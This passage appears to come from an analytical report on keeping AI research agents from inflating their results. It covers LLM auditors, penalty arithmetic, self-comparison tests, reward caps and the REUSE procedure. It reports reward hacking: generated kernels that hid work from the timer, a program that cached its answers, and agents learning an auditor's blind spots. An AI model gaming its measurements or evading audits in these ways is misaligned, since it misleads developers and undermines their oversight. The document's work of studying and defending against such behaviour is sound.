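An auditor can look for flaws after the agent has finished. Luo and colleagues tested how well this works by giving a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They looked at four flaws: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and inserted some of the flaws by hand because the agents had produced too few.

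| What the auditor read | Accuracy | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. The logs and code helped it detect all four flaws. With them, it caught 87% of the projects with unsuitable benchmarks but also flagged 42% of the sound ones.

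An accuracy of 74% may be good enough to help a human reviewer, but it is much less reassuring for a reward that a developer applies thousands of times. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts and inflates the margin in 2,000 of them. At the better error rates, the auditor flags 1,566 of the inflated attempts and 2,400 of the honest ones, so about 60% of the flags are wrong. The other 434 inflated attempts pass. They make up 7% of the attempts that pass, down from 20% before the audit, but they are still enough to fill a list of the 100 largest margins.

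These figures are for one check per attempt. If the auditor looked for all four flaws and its errors were independent, only 23% of honest attempts would pass every check.

The effect on training depends on what a flag costs. Let m be the margin from an honest comparison and g the amount that inflating adds. The auditor flags a share D of inflated attempts and a share F of honest ones, and a flagged attempt loses its margin and pays a penalty P. The expected rewards are

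honest: (1 − F) × m − F × P

inflated: (1 − D) × (m + g) − D × P

Honesty pays better if

P > g × (1 − D) / (D − F) − m

Suppose the agent's method is exactly as good as the strongest competitor, so m = 0, and inflating the margin adds 5 points. If the auditor sees the logs and code, a penalty of about 2.3 points is enough to give honesty the higher average reward. If the auditor sees only the paper, the penalty has to be about 98 points, because the auditor flags honest and inflated attempts at nearly the same rate. If the only penalty is losing the margin, an agent with m = 0 gains on average from inflating unless the auditor catches every case. This matters because agents often fail to beat a strong baseline honestly.

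The calculation also assumes the error rates stay the same during training. Luo and colleagues measured them on flaws that no agent had learned to hide, and they warn that their methods may not work against deliberate evasion. The agent learns something about the auditor's mistakes from every reward. If the auditor consistently misses one kind of flaw, training will favour that kind, and D will fall. Repeating the audit helps only if the errors are independent. A majority vote of three independent audits would flag 88% of inflated attempts and 22% of honest ones, but the same model reading the same files will tend to repeat its mistakes.

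A stronger auditor than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, would presumably do better, but it still couldn't find what the logs leave out. The system that runs the experiments should therefore write the logs, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The four flaws in the experiment did not include under-tuned baselines. Part of checking for under-tuning needs no judgement, because a simple program can count the trials each method received. Deciding whether the baseline's search range was reasonable is harder.

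An auditor could also retune the baseline in a random 5% of attempts. If retuning always detects a weak baseline and never flags an honest agent, then D = 0.05 and F = 0, and the penalty has to exceed 19g − m. For a gap of 5 points and m = 0, that is 95 points, about as much as with the paper-only audit. But honest attempts would not be penalized, and the agent couldn't avoid the penalty by writing a more convincing report.

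### Comparing a method with itself

The developer can test for bias by copying the agent's baseline, labeling the copy "new method" and running the agent's whole comparison on the pair. Because the two methods are identical, the true advantage is zero, so an average margin clearly above zero reveals a bias.

The test detects any advantage that depends on which method is labeled new. In the earlier example, if the procedure gives the new method 99 trials and the baseline only one, the copy wins by about 2.5 points. The test also detects a longer training run for one side, a timer that slows down only the old program, or a rule that reports one side's best seed and the other's worst. The developer could subtract the copy's margin from the agent's reward, so that the agent gains little from such tricks.

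The test misses anything that affects both copies equally. If the search range is tied to the method rather than the label, both copies get the same poor range and the margin is zero. The unfair comparison between SGD and Adam would pass, because two copies of Adam with the default ε perform identically. A missing competitor doesn't affect the result either.

Comparing identical copies of a method detects biased dataset selection only when the selection exploits chance. If chance accounts for 36% of the variance in the margins, and the procedure reports the best four of 13 datasets after seeing the results, the test gives a margin of about 0.64 points. If the agent instead chose four datasets beforehand because they suit its method, the test gives zero, because that advantage disappears when both sides run the same method.

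The agent must not be able to recognise the test, or it could behave well only while being tested. The developer therefore needs the comparison to be a finished program that runs without the agent's help. This is difficult if the agent makes choices during the comparison, such as when to stop tuning.

Random variation can also hide a bias. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point and the runs are independent, the developer needs about 16 repetitions for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point bias at the 5% significance level. In a related test, Budanaz and colleagues repeated identical agent runs 20 times, and speedups on one program ranged from 0.51× to 100×. They calculate that a comparison with one run on each of 40 programs can detect only speed differences of at least roughly 1.3× to 2×. Their test includes variation in the agent's ideas, so rerunning a finished comparison should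 be less noisy.

### Capping the reward

A cap limits how much the agent can gain from an absurdly weak baseline. Developers already use caps when they train models to write faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU. The reward in that training is usually the speedup over a reference program.

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, subtract the average reward, divide by the standard deviation and limit the result to between −1.5 and 1.5.
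- Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, give a speedup s a reward of 0.375 × (log₂ s)², up to a maximum of 1.5, which it reaches at 4×. Code that compiles and gives correct answers earns separate rewards.
- The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a reward that grows with the speedup up to 3×. It also clips rewards that lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average of the last 100.

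In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to parallel queues that the timer didn't measure, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×. Li and colleagues fixed the timer, and they also remeasure any speedup above 3× on another GPU and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This catches a faulty measurement but not a slow baseline, which would be slow on both GPUs.

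Liu and colleagues say their cap is meant to keep training stable, mainly when timings are noisy. It would do little about a moderately weak baseline. A new program that is really 1.4 times as fast as the reference gets a reward of 0.09. If the agent could make the reference take twice as long, the apparent speedup would be 2.8× and the reward 0.83, about nine times as much. The cap removes the incentive to slow the reference further once the apparent speedup reaches 4×, but many useful tricks for inflating the speedup stay below that.

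CUDA-L1 shows how much the choice of reference can matter below a cap. On 50 tasks involving complete neural networks, the generated programs averaged a 2.96× speedup over the default reference, but 1.62× over a version that a standard compiler had optimised. An agent that chose the default reference could report the larger figure without reaching a cap of 3× or 4×.

Caps also discard information about the best attempts. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, a cap of 3 points makes the ten or so with collapsed baselines tie with about 17 ordinary ones. Choosing randomly among these 27 gives an expected true advantage of about 1.1 points, the same as choosing the largest margin without a cap. The cap is more useful in training, where it stops a few collapsed baselines from outweighing all the other attempts.

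A cap can interfere with other safeguards, such as random audits. A limit of 1.5 standard deviations in both directions also shrinks the large, rare penalties that make those audits work, so the developer would have to apply the penalties after the cap.

### Reusing one test set

Even with a fixed baseline and set of tasks, an agent that tests hundreds of ideas on the same examples will eventually find some that score well by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with REUSE, a procedure for systems that improve in rounds. In each round, an AI proposes several changes, and the procedure either promotes one to replace the current version or rejects them all.

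Ordinary corrections for repeated testing assume that nobody used the test set to design the candidates. This assumption fails when the AI uses earlier test results to decide what to try next. REUSE hides the scores and shows the AI only which candidate, if any, was promoted. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the history of these decisions, and the number of possible histories is finite. REUSE divides its total allowed error among these possible histories.

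Suppose there are K candidates per round, and p promotions have occurred before round t. The promotions could have happened in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C counts the possible combinations, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. With a total error probability of α, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

With α = 0.05 and K = 8, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round. In the tenth round, after two promotions, it is about 2 in a billion. On a pass-or-fail test, REUSE counts only the tasks where the candidate and the current version get different results. With 200 such tasks in the tenth round, the candidate has to win about 142 of them, compared with 113 in a single ordinary test at the 5% level.

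Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that predicts forest types, using 30 runs of 200 rounds each and 2,000 test examples. Promoting the best-scoring candidate each time produced about 390 promotions across all runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE promoted about three candidates per run, all of them real improvements. The final accuracy gains were almost equal, at 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points.

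REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promoted version is better than the one it replaced on the population the test examples came from. This covers sampling error, the risk that a result on 2,000 examples doesn't hold for the rest of the population, but it doesn't make the starting version stronger. If an agent's untuned baseline scores 76 and its new method scores 80, REUSE can correctly certify the 4-point improvement even if the strongest competitor scores 81.

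REUSE also requires a test set that is independent of the starting version and the development data. An agent that chooses its datasets after running experiments on them violates this condition. REUSE can't supply a graded margin as a reward during the search, because each exact score would reveal more about the test set than the proof allows. A developer could instead use REUSE to decide which of the agent's methods to keep, which would reduce the part of the selection gap that comes from luck.

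### Taking the baseline away from the agent

Alternatively, a separate team or program can choose, tune and run the baseline, and score both methods on tasks the agent didn't select. Budanaz and colleagues do this with a judging program that times both methods on hidden inputs and credits only statistically significant speedups. Automatic checks sent 54 of 10,633 submissions to people, few enough for them to inspect each one.

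The agent can then no longer widen the omission gap or the tuning gap, but the team can still leave either one by overlooking a strong competitor or tuning it badly. Some of the selection gap can also remain, because the team's tasks may happen to favour the new method and the agent can still fit its method to the test. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately used fixed inputs, one agent's program stored its earlier answer and scored a speedup of 5,309×. On new inputs, the same program was 20 times as fast as the baseline.
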